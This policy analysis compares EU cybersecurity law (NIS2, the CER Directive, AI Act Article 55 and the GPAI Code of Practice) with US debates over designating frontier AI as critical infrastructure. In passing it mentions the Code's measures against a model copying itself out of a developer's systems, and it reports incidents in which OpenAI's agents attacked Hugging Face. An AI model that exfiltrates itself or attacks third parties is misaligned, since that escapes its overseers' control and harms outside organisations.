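British officials decide one by one which systems are critical, whereas the EU mostly relies on a list of organisation types in its NIS2 directive. The list has no entry for AI model developers. But the EU's AI Act separately requires the companies behind the most capable models to secure them, which no US federal law yet does.

### The NIS2 lists and the size test

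Annex I of the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) lists 11 "sectors of high criticality", including energy, health, digital infrastructure and IT services for businesses. Annex II lists seven "other critical sectors", including food, chemicals, research, and digital providers such as search engines. Within each sector, the annexes name particular types of entity, and a company must match one of those types to be covered.

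The directive normally applies to medium-sized and large organisations. Under the EU's standard definition, a medium-sized company has at least 50 staff, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. A government can include a smaller organisation if, for example, it is the country's only provider of an essential service, or if disrupting it could seriously affect public safety. The organisation must still be of a type listed in the directive, so a government could not use this power to add an AI developer merely because it was important. The government could probably cover such a developer through a separate national law, because NIS2 sets only a minimum.

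Large companies of a type listed in Annex I are "essential entities". A company is large if it has at least 250 staff, or a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Most other companies in scope, including nearly all those in Annex II, are "important entities". Both classes have the same security and reporting duties, but authorities may inspect an essential entity at any time, while they act against an important one only when something suggests that it has broken the rules.

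A directive binds companies only through national law. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass the necessary laws. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them, including France and Ireland, because they had not reported doing so in full.

### How an AI developer can fall within NIS2

Neither annex to the NIS2 Directive lists training a general-purpose model or offering one to customers, so a developer has duties under the directive only if it also carries out a listed activity.

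General-purpose AI providers are most likely to fall under NIS2 as providers of cloud computing, which the directive defines as a digital service that gives customers "on-demand administration and broad remote access" to a scalable, elastic pool of shared computing resources. A developer that rents out chips clearly provides such a service. It is less clear whether a developer that sells a model's answers over the internet does. The directive's recitals count software and applications as computing resources, which favours including it, but a customer who sends a question to a model does not administer anything in the ordinary sense.

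Developers that house other companies' machines provide a data centre service. The recitals exclude data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes, so a site that trains only its owner's models would not count, regardless of its size. The British bill would cover such a site above 10 megawatts. A developer could also count as a managed service provider if its AI agents ran customers' networks. A chatbot that searches the whole web might count as an online search engine.

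A laboratory that sells nothing may fall under NIS2 through the last entry in Annex II, "research organisations". These are bodies whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. The definition fits a start-up with an exceptional unreleased model better than it fits OpenAI, whose main business is now selling services. The American state laws exempt such a start-up from their heavier duties because its revenue is too low, but NIS2 could cover it once it had 50 staff, provided it did its research in the EU.

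Jurisdiction depends on how a provider is classified. For a research organisation, the member state where it is established has jurisdiction. For cloud, data centre and managed service providers, the member state where they mainly take their cybersecurity decisions has jurisdiction. If they take those decisions outside the EU, jurisdiction falls to the member state where they carry out cybersecurity operations or, if that cannot be determined, the one where they have the most employees. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers services.

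### NIS2's security, reporting and management duties

Companies must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, considering the state of the art, the cost and the risk. The required minimum includes risk analysis, incident handling, backups, supplier security, encryption policies, access control and staff security. Most of these measures would help protect model weights, but the list doesn't specify how capable an attacker a company must be able to stop.

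The NIS2 duty covers the systems that a company uses "for their operations or for the provision of their services". This scope is potentially much broader than that of the British bill, which would protect a developer's running service but probably not its research systems. If a developer comes under NIS2 because it rents out chips, its duties seem to extend to the network where it keeps its unreleased models.

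A company must report a significant incident to a national authority or to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), in three stages:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, the company sends an early warning that states, where relevant, whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends an initial assessment of the severity and impact, with any technical traces of the attacker that it has found.
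3. Within a month of the 72-hour notification, it sends a final report on the likely cause, the damage and the remedies. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report then and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

The first deadline is two days shorter than the one in the proposed CIRCIA rule. The authority must respond without undue delay, within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and give technical support if the company asks for it.

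Theft of weights is an incident under NIS2, because the definition covers any event that compromises the confidentiality of data. It is significant if it could cause the company severe financial loss or considerable damage to others. An implementing regulation that the Commission adopted in October 2024 sets a more specific test for cloud, data centre and managed service providers, among others. Under that test, an incident is significant if it could lead to the theft of the company's trade secrets. The company could therefore have to report an intruder who copied only a short document about a training method, whereas under CISA's proposal it could dispute whether a report was required.

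A company's management body must approve and oversee its security measures and take training, and member states must ensure that managers can be held liable for breaches. If an essential entity misses a deadline for correcting serious failings, the authorities can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive acting as a manager. The maximum fine for an essential entity must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of the whole group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an important entity, the figures are €7 million and 1.4 per cent.

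### The CER Directive

The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive deals with threats such as floods, sabotage and terrorism, and leaves cybersecurity to the NIS2 Directive. Member states choose critical entities one by one, and had to identify them by 17 July 2026 and notify each within a month. Most of a company's duties begin ten months after it is notified, or by about June 2027 for the first group. The Commission has until July 2027 to report on how far member states have complied.

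A critical entity must belong to a category in the directive's annex, provide an essential service, and have critical infrastructure in the country that identifies it. An incident must also be able to seriously disrupt an essential service. Governments judge the seriousness of the disruption by the number of users, how much other sectors depend on the service, the company's market share, and whether customers have alternatives. These criteria suit an outage at an AI developer much better than a theft of its model weights.

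This annex does not list AI developers either. It lists cloud and data centre providers under digital infrastructure but omits managed service providers and research organisations, two categories through which an AI developer could fall under NIS2. This directive also exempts digital infrastructure from nearly all its duties, because NIS2 already requires these companies to protect their systems physically as well as electronically (*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, recital 31).

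Identification would still have some effect on a developer that ran a data centre for others. It would make the company an essential entity under NIS2 whatever its size and entitle it to government support, which may include exercises, training and money.

The exemption also removes a benefit that a frontier developer would value. Other critical entities can, in justified cases, ask the state to check the backgrounds of people in sensitive roles, such as an engineer who works on a water company's control systems. Each check must cover identity and criminal records, and the recitals allow governments to draw on intelligence too. American developers have no such service, and a European cloud or data centre company gets one only if national law goes further than the directive. A company that trains frontier models therefore has no right under EU law to a check on someone who can copy them.

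### What Article 55 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure because of its capabilities. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). The provider must also report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

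This duty applies regardless of how many hospitals use a model or whether the developer also runs a cloud service. The act's recitals list model theft and accidental leaks as dangers, and suggest securing weights, algorithms, servers and data. The act comes closer than any other nationwide or bloc-wide law to covering what a frontier developer has to protect.

The act's reach over unreleased models is less certain. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The two statements are compatible if a company later sells the model in Europe. But a model that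 a company builds for its own researchers and never sells there may fall outside Article 55, even if it is the company's most capable model.

Arab48 notes that the act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk, so developers that publish their weights are not automatically exempt.

The act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Secretly copying a model's weights causes none of these immediately, so the act has the same weakness as California's law. The EU has tried to fix this in a separate document.

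### The Code of Practice and the attackers it names

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still satisfy Article 55. It has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", under a provision reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

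The Code calls for each signatory to set a security goal that states which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. An earlier draft called for at least the third of RAND's five security levels, but the final Code does not specify a level.

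The Code's list does not name foreign states, but they could count as expected attackers. Anthropic could hardly claim not to expect them, because it has publicly discussed its weakness against state-backed hackers. A company with a less capable model might argue that no state would bother to attack it. Under the Code, the company judges this first and the Commission afterwards, whereas the American nuclear regulator tells each operator what kind of attacker to prepare for.

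Most of the Code's recommended measures concern model weights. A developer should keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypt the weights, restrict access to them, run background checks on people with access, and have outsiders test its defences. It should also guard against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. Signatories can choose other measures that achieve the same purpose. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than a model anyone can download, and it ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

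The Code also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of weights, within five days. The deadline is two days when a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The five-day deadline is slower than NIS2's, but it applies to developers that NIS2 does not cover. The rule can also cover a developer whose model attacks somebody else, which CISA's proposed rule probably would not do. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

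Companies that follow the Code decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who checks that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets these roles and includes a checklist for assigning them. The Code has no equivalent to the personal liability of managers under NIS2.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

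The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission could not penalise anyone until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office used those powers on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the supervision before then as very cooperative.

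Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's requests to some developers of the most advanced models covered cybersecurity and the protection of physical infrastructure. She said the main concern was how companies prevented "humans or AI" from stealing the model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It sent a separate set of requests, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies.

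The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reported that companies are legally required to answer, and that one that does not may get a second request, which carries a fine for not answering. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office next evaluates the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, and can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover.

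On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. Taking a model off the European market might well push its developer to improve security, but it would not affect a stolen copy.

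In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies. As of early December, there were no known findings that a developer had broken Article 55 and no known fines under it. The most important open question about the article is whether the Commission will accept defences at about RAND's level 3 as "adequate". The Commission has not published the replies, so outsiders may learn the answer only from its first penalty.

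### Mistral and a US developer compared

Mistral sells models and, through a business it announced in 2025, computing capacity. The second company in the table is an American developer that sells access to its models through an Irish subsidiary, rents computing capacity from other companies and makes its security decisions in San Francisco. The table is based on the assumptions that both companies have trained a model above the EU's threshold and that France and Ireland apply NIS2 as written.

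| | Mistral | US developer with an Irish subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Is it within NIS2? | Yes, as a cloud provider | Only if selling access to a model is cloud computing, or if it manages customers' systems |
| Class under NIS2 | Essential, if it counts as large | Probably essential, if the group's size counts |
| Lead country under NIS2 | France, if it takes its security decisions there | Ireland, if its EU security operations or most of its EU staff are there |
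| First report if someone steals weights | 24 hours under NIS2, five days under the Code | Five days if it signed the Code, and 24 hours if NIS2 applies |
| CER Directive | France could identify it, with few direct duties | Unlikely, without critical infrastructure in Ireland |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Applies, with the Commission as supervisor | Applies, with the Commission as supervisor |

Mistral's duties are clearer than its American rival's and probably heavier, although its model weights are less attractive to spies than those of the leading American companies. NIS2 covers Mistral because it rents out chips. If it sold that business, its status under NIS2 would be as uncertain as its American rival's.

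The American company's weights are probably in the United States, on computers that the parent company controls. NIS2 puts the duty on the entity that provides the service in Europe. If that entity is the Irish subsidiary, Irish officials could require it to manage the risks from its direct suppliers, including the parent, but they would struggle to inspect a training cluster in Texas. Moving the European security team to Munich might also move the company from Irish to German supervision. The AI Act avoids this problem because its duties fall on whoever places the model on the EU market, wherever the computers are.

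### Proposals for one reporting point

A single theft could oblige Mistral to report to the French authorities and the AI Office, and also to the data protection regulator if the thief took personal data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify such reporting through the Digital Omnibus. Companies would submit cybersecurity and data protection reports through one entry point run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which would pass them to the right authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2025) marks the changes the Omnibus would make to the CER Directive. A developer would probably still have to send its AI Act report separately, since the proposal dealt mainly with other laws.

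In January 2026 the Commission also proposed to amend NIS2. The changes would clarify which companies the directive covers and which country supervises them, reduce the compliance burden on smaller firms, and give ENISA a larger role in supervising companies that operate across borders. They might help settle the Irish case, but they are not known to add AI developers to the annexes.

Neither proposal was known to have become law by early December 2026. A separate measure, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the AI Act in July, but the Commission still asked developers about Article 55 a month later. The next obvious chance to add AI developers to NIS2 is the review due by 17 October 2027, in which the Commission must consider whether the directive still lists the right sectors and types of entity.

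### Duties without much protection

Americans who want frontier AI designated as critical infrastructure usually want binding security standards and government help in meeting them. The EU already has much of the binding regulation without such a designation. Developers are legally required to secure their most capable models, a regulator can demand evidence, and violations can bring substantial fines. ARI would need new legislation from Congress to achieve the same. The European standard is still vague, however, because Article 55 requires only an "adequate" level of protection, and no rule requires inspectors to test security by trying to steal a file of dummy weights.

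The AI Act gives general-purpose AI providers almost no access to government threat intelligence. The AI Office can ask a company how it protects itself against spies, but it is a civilian regulator with no intelligence service to tell the company who is targeting it. Governments keep responsibility for national security under the EU treaties, and NIS2 does not require them to disclose information if doing so would harm their essential security interests. A developer's access to secret warnings therefore depends on its ties to national governments. French officials have good reason to warn Mistral about a foreign spy, while an American developer's Irish subsidiary would probably learn more from the US government.

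NIS2 offers practical help, much of it similar to CISA's free services. National CSIRTs must send warnings to companies of the types it lists and help them respond to incidents. On request, they also help monitor a company's network and scan it for serious weaknesses. CSIRTs may prioritize the greatest risks, so a company cannot count on immediate attention. A developer that only trains and sells models may not qualify for this help. Mistral can request a scan that covers the network holding its weights because it also rents out chips, while a rival with no cloud business has no equivalent right, even if its model is better.

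## Real protection, symbolism or entrenchment

In the United States, designating frontier AI would not by itself impose duties like those in Europe, so people disagree about what it would achieve. Supporters expect it to improve protection for developers, while sceptics expect it to be mostly symbolic. Other critics fear that it would help the largest developers keep smaller rivals out of the market.

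### The case for real protection

Supporters point out that government resources are limited, and Johnson, the CyberScoop reporter, writes that critical infrastructure status has a real influence on how agencies divide them. But CISA does not set its priorities by sector alone. In May 2026 Andersen said the agency was working to prioritise individual owners and operators, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*. A developer could therefore rank high without a new sector, and a designated developer could still rank below a large electric utility. Andersen also wanted to invest in quick recovery, which does not help against theft.

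Designation would also give developers a named federal contact. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says data centres lack the status that triggers federal coordination under NSM-22. Frontier developers already deal with several agencies, but they would gain one with a legal duty to coordinate the others, which would help during a break-in.

Developers have much less need for designation as a legal basis for sharing information, because the 2015 information-sharing act already covers them as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have also proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about cyber threats, biological threats and loss of control, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Congress could pass that exemption whether or not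 AI is designated.

Supporters disagree about whether designation should be a first step towards binding rules. ARI wants Congress to authorise security baselines. Travis Rosiek of Rubrik, which sells data recovery software, argued in SC Media that designation should unlock resources without becoming a "regulatory hammer". The best evidence of what designation leads to when Congress adds no security rules comes from elections.

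### Election infrastructure since 2017

In 2016 Russian hackers probed American election systems and broke into the Illinois voter registration database. That August Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, raised the idea of designating election systems as critical infrastructure on a call with state election officials. Several objected, and he waited until after the election.

On 6 January 2017, the day the intelligence agencies published their assessment of Russian interference, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson designated election infrastructure as a subsector of government facilities. He did so in a written statement and needed no vote in Congress. The subsector included polling places, voting machines, voter registration databases and the systems that report results.

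The Secretary acknowledged in his statement that many state and local officials opposed the decision. States run American elections, and officials such as Brian Kemp, then Georgia's secretary of state, feared a federal takeover. The National Association of Secretaries of State passed a resolution against the designation in February. The Secretary replied that the designation gave the federal government no new power over elections and that his department would help only those who asked.

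Opponents also said that states could get the department's help without a designation, and they had a point. The Secretary later told a House committee that 33 states and 36 cities and counties had used its scanning tools or sought its advice before the 2016 election.

A council of federal, state and local officials first met in October 2017, and voting machine companies formed their own council early the next year. In March 2018 the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, used federal money to open a centre for sharing election information. By the end of that year all 50 states and more than 1,000 local election offices had joined. Membership later passed 3,000, although the country has at least 8,000 local election jurisdictions. In February 2020 the Government Accountability Office reported that officials in seven of the eight states it contacted were satisfied with CISA's election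 work.

The most sensitive help came slowly. It was September 2017, eight months after the designation, before the department told election officials in 21 states that Russian hackers had targeted them. In March 2018 Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen told senators that only about 20 of some 150 eligible state officials had full security clearances. States also waited up to nine months for the most thorough security assessments, until the department moved election offices ahead of other applicants. That change is fairly good evidence that official priority can matter.

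New equipment required money from Congress, which provided $380 million in election grants in 2018 and another $425 million for 2020. CISA's director at the time estimated that 95 per cent of votes in 2020 had a paper record, up from 82 per cent in 2016. States made that change for several reasons, and the designation did not require it.

In February 2025 CISA suspended its election security work for a review and put more than a dozen staff on leave. It also stopped funding the election information-sharing centre, which then closed. The National Association of Secretaries of State, which had opposed the designation eight years earlier, asked the new Secretary to preserve the services.

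As far as is known, the subsector has kept its status. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Secretary, as head of the sector's lead agency, to assess the security of voting systems connected to the internet. States had lost much of the help that came with designation, but the federal government could still use that status to justify examining their systems.

### Is a label without regulation only symbolic?

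Designation can be called symbolic because it imposes no duties and the agencies behind it are weak. Jacob Krell, the security vendor quoted earlier on data centres, told ClearanceJobs that policymakers would "trade substance for ceremony" if CISA lost capacity while data centres grew more important. He thought designation could still help if it produced clear ownership and a workable response to incidents.

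The election designation partly supports his view. For about seven years it had staff and money, and officials who had resisted it came to value the result. But it's hard to say how much the designation contributed, because many states had accepted help before it, and Russian interference would have pressured the department anyway. The councils probably made cooperation easier among officials who did not trust each other. Without a statute guaranteeing the services, the administration could withdraw many of them within weeks.

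The designation also led to few rules. Its main regulatory effect so far is in CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule, which would require election technology suppliers of any size to report serious incidents. That proposal came seven years after the designation and rests on a separate act of Congress.

Frontier developers can buy much of the help that county election offices needed, so they would lose less than the counties did if CISA's budget fell again. They would miss classified warnings and security clearances, which were also the slowest benefits to reach election officials. Giving clearances to security staff at five companies should be easier than giving them to officials in 50 states, if the government wants to.

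Federal rules for AI companies would face a smaller constitutional obstacle than federal rules for elections, which states run. Designation might therefore lead to regulation more easily for AI, although Congress would still have to pass it.

Designation might also warn foreign governments. In 2017 the Secretary of Homeland Security said that designating election infrastructure showed other countries and Americans that it had federal protection. In 2015 UN members endorsed a norm that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. The norm might help hold a government accountable for sabotaging a frontier developer's service, but states that spy on each other are unlikely to regard it as a ban on theft.

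### What developers have asked for

Anthropic came close to asking for designation in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), which recommended treating advanced AI as "something akin to" critical infrastructure in how closely companies and government work together. Anthropic suggested a special subsector of the information technology sector, so that developers and agencies could share information about well-resourced attackers. It thought many security measures could begin voluntarily, but that the government might later require them through procurement or regulation.

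Two years later, in its advice on the administration's AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) called powerful AI a "critical national asset". It asked for classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies, similar to the information-sharing centres that critical infrastructure sectors use. It also asked for faster clearances, new security standards for computing clusters, and procurement requirements that reward better security. Most of these proposals directly address the theft of model weights, and agencies could do much of this work without creating a sector.

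OpenAI's advice on the same plan had a different emphasis. Lehane (2025), writing for the company, proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership with a single "front door" at the Commerce Department. Participating companies would receive classified threat intelligence, protection for the information they shared, and easier routes to government contracts. They would also get liability protections, including relief from state laws on frontier model security. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), Lehane said part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff".

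In its *FMF Response* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, did not mention designation. It asked for voluntary testing by government experts, better science and more information sharing among agencies. Its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the submission may reflect only what six competitors could agree on.

All four documents predate ARI's proposal and the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since moved towards binding rules. NDTV Profit reported in September 2026 that the company supported the framework from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and a separate Senate proposal. "Whatever we can get through," Lehane said. But OpenAI's 2025 proposal is still evidence of how a large company might try to use designation, because it combined access, contracts and legal protection in one bargain.

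### Would designation entrench the largest developers?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, has argued that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could keep them ahead by letting them set standards for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said the companies were asking for "barriers to entry" and that this sounded like "moat digging". Experts quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) also thought the companies were trying to set the terms of their own oversight. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

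Those critics were talking about safety rules and antitrust exemptions, not critical infrastructure. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, comes closer to that subject in RedState, where he imagines a few AI companies as "indispensable national assets", with heavy oversight, protection from lawsuits and few competitors. He concedes there is "scant evidence" of such an arrangement. But designation could favour large companies in several ways, some much more plausible than others.

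#### Compliance costs

Designation alone would cost a start-up nothing, but binding rules could be expensive, and banking shows how unevenly such costs can fall. In *Scale Matters* (2016), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Dahl, Meyer and Neely used survey data to compare compliance costs at American community banks. Banks with under $100 million in assets spent the equivalent of 8.7 per cent of their non-interest expenses on compliance, compared with 2.9 per cent for banks with between $1 billion and $10 billion. The study covers banking rules in general, not security rules, but a small AI laboratory would face the same problem of fixed costs.

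Legislators can reduce the problem with tiered duties like those in the state AI laws, though these exempt some laboratories with valuable weights. They could also subsidise security for small AI developers. When Congress decided that small telecommunications carriers should remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, it set up a fund to repay them. It initially provided $1.9 billion against approved costs of nearly $5 billion, so many rural carriers had to wait until December 2024 for Congress to authorise the rest. A subsidy for AI developers would need enough money from the start.

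#### Access to officials and intelligence

The risk of entrenchment would exist even if designation imposed no duties. In 2016, eight of the largest American banks formed a centre to study systemic cyber risks with the government. They were among the companies on the federal list of critical infrastructure created under President Obama's 2013 order. Thousands of smaller financial firms had a separate information-sharing centre but did not belong to the one the eight banks formed.

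There is no good public evidence that the large banks gained a commercial advantage from this access. They had a reasonable case for meeting separately, since a failure at one of them could spread through the financial system. A similar group of AI developers would be more worrying, because officials are still deciding how to regulate the industry and would hear mainly from its largest companies. Agencies could reduce any advantage to large developers by sending smaller ones an unclassified version of each warning and by keeping discussions of regulation out of security briefings. OpenAI's own proposal would have admitted start-ups as well as large companies.

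#### An expectation of rescue

In 1984, after the government rescued Continental Illinois, the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that regulators would not let the 11 largest American banks fail. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw later found that share prices rose for the banks covered by the policy and fell for the others, so investors evidently valued the assurance.

Critical infrastructure status carries no such assurance. But a company judged important to national security can get government money in a crisis. In 2020 Congress set aside $17 billion in pandemic loans for businesses "critical to maintaining national security". The Treasury lent $700 million of it to YRC Worldwide, a struggling trucking company that carried freight for the military, and took about 30 per cent of its shares. A congressional oversight commission questioned whether YRC was critical to national security.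 Designation would give an AI developer an argument for similar treatment.

Federal financial support for a frontier AI company is plausible. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal backstop for its computing investments, then withdrew the remark. Sam Altman said the company did not want government guarantees, and the White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout. Officials could make that refusal more credible by planning how to keep a vital service running without rescuing its owners. For example, the California utility PG&E kept supplying electricity to its customers after it went bankrupt in 2019.

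Companies do not always want to be designated as important. The insurer MetLife sued to remove its designation as systemically important, which would have brought stricter supervision, and won in 2016. The case suggests that the best protection against an unearned subsidy is to attach burdensome conditions to the status.

#### Preference in government contracts

Security requirements can favour established suppliers even if officials treat every bidder equally. Cloud companies often spend more than $1 million on federal security approval before they earn anything from it, and a start-up may not be able to wait that long for income. The easier route to contracts that OpenAI has proposed would therefore be very valuable to companies in the programme. An open standard, with help for small applicants, would be fairer than giving designated companies priority.

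Strategic importance does not guarantee contracts, as Anthropic found in 2026. On 27 February, during a dispute over how the military could use its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, called the statement a power play aimed at destroying the company. By May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the declaration and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The company's strategic importance probably helped to create this exception.

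#### A defence against restriction

A designated developer could argue that slowing or restricting it would endanger the country. American officials have made this argument for AT&T, the telephone company. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from its equipment maker, Western Electric. The Defense Department urged the Justice Department not to press the case, and a 1956 settlement left the two companies together. In 1981 the Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the Justice Department to drop a later antitrust case because the military depended on AT&T's network. The Justice Department persisted, and AT&T agreed to a break-up in 1982.

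The argument helped a company again in 2019, when the Defense and Energy Departments backed the chipmaker Qualcomm's request to suspend an antitrust order. An appeals court granted the request, citing national security concerns among other reasons, and later overturned the order on antitrust grounds. In each of these cases, the argument rested on the government's actual dependence on the company, not on a formal critical infrastructure designation. An AI developer with large military contracts could make the same argument today.

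Designation would make it easier for a developer to argue against enforcement, especially if a regulator wanted to stop it from running an unsafe model that hospitals relied on. Congress could state that the status gives no protection from antitrust, safety or liability law. That would help in court, but hospitals would still depend on the model. Hospitals and agencies would also need a second supplier, or a tested way of working without the model, before a regulator could safely order a shutdown.
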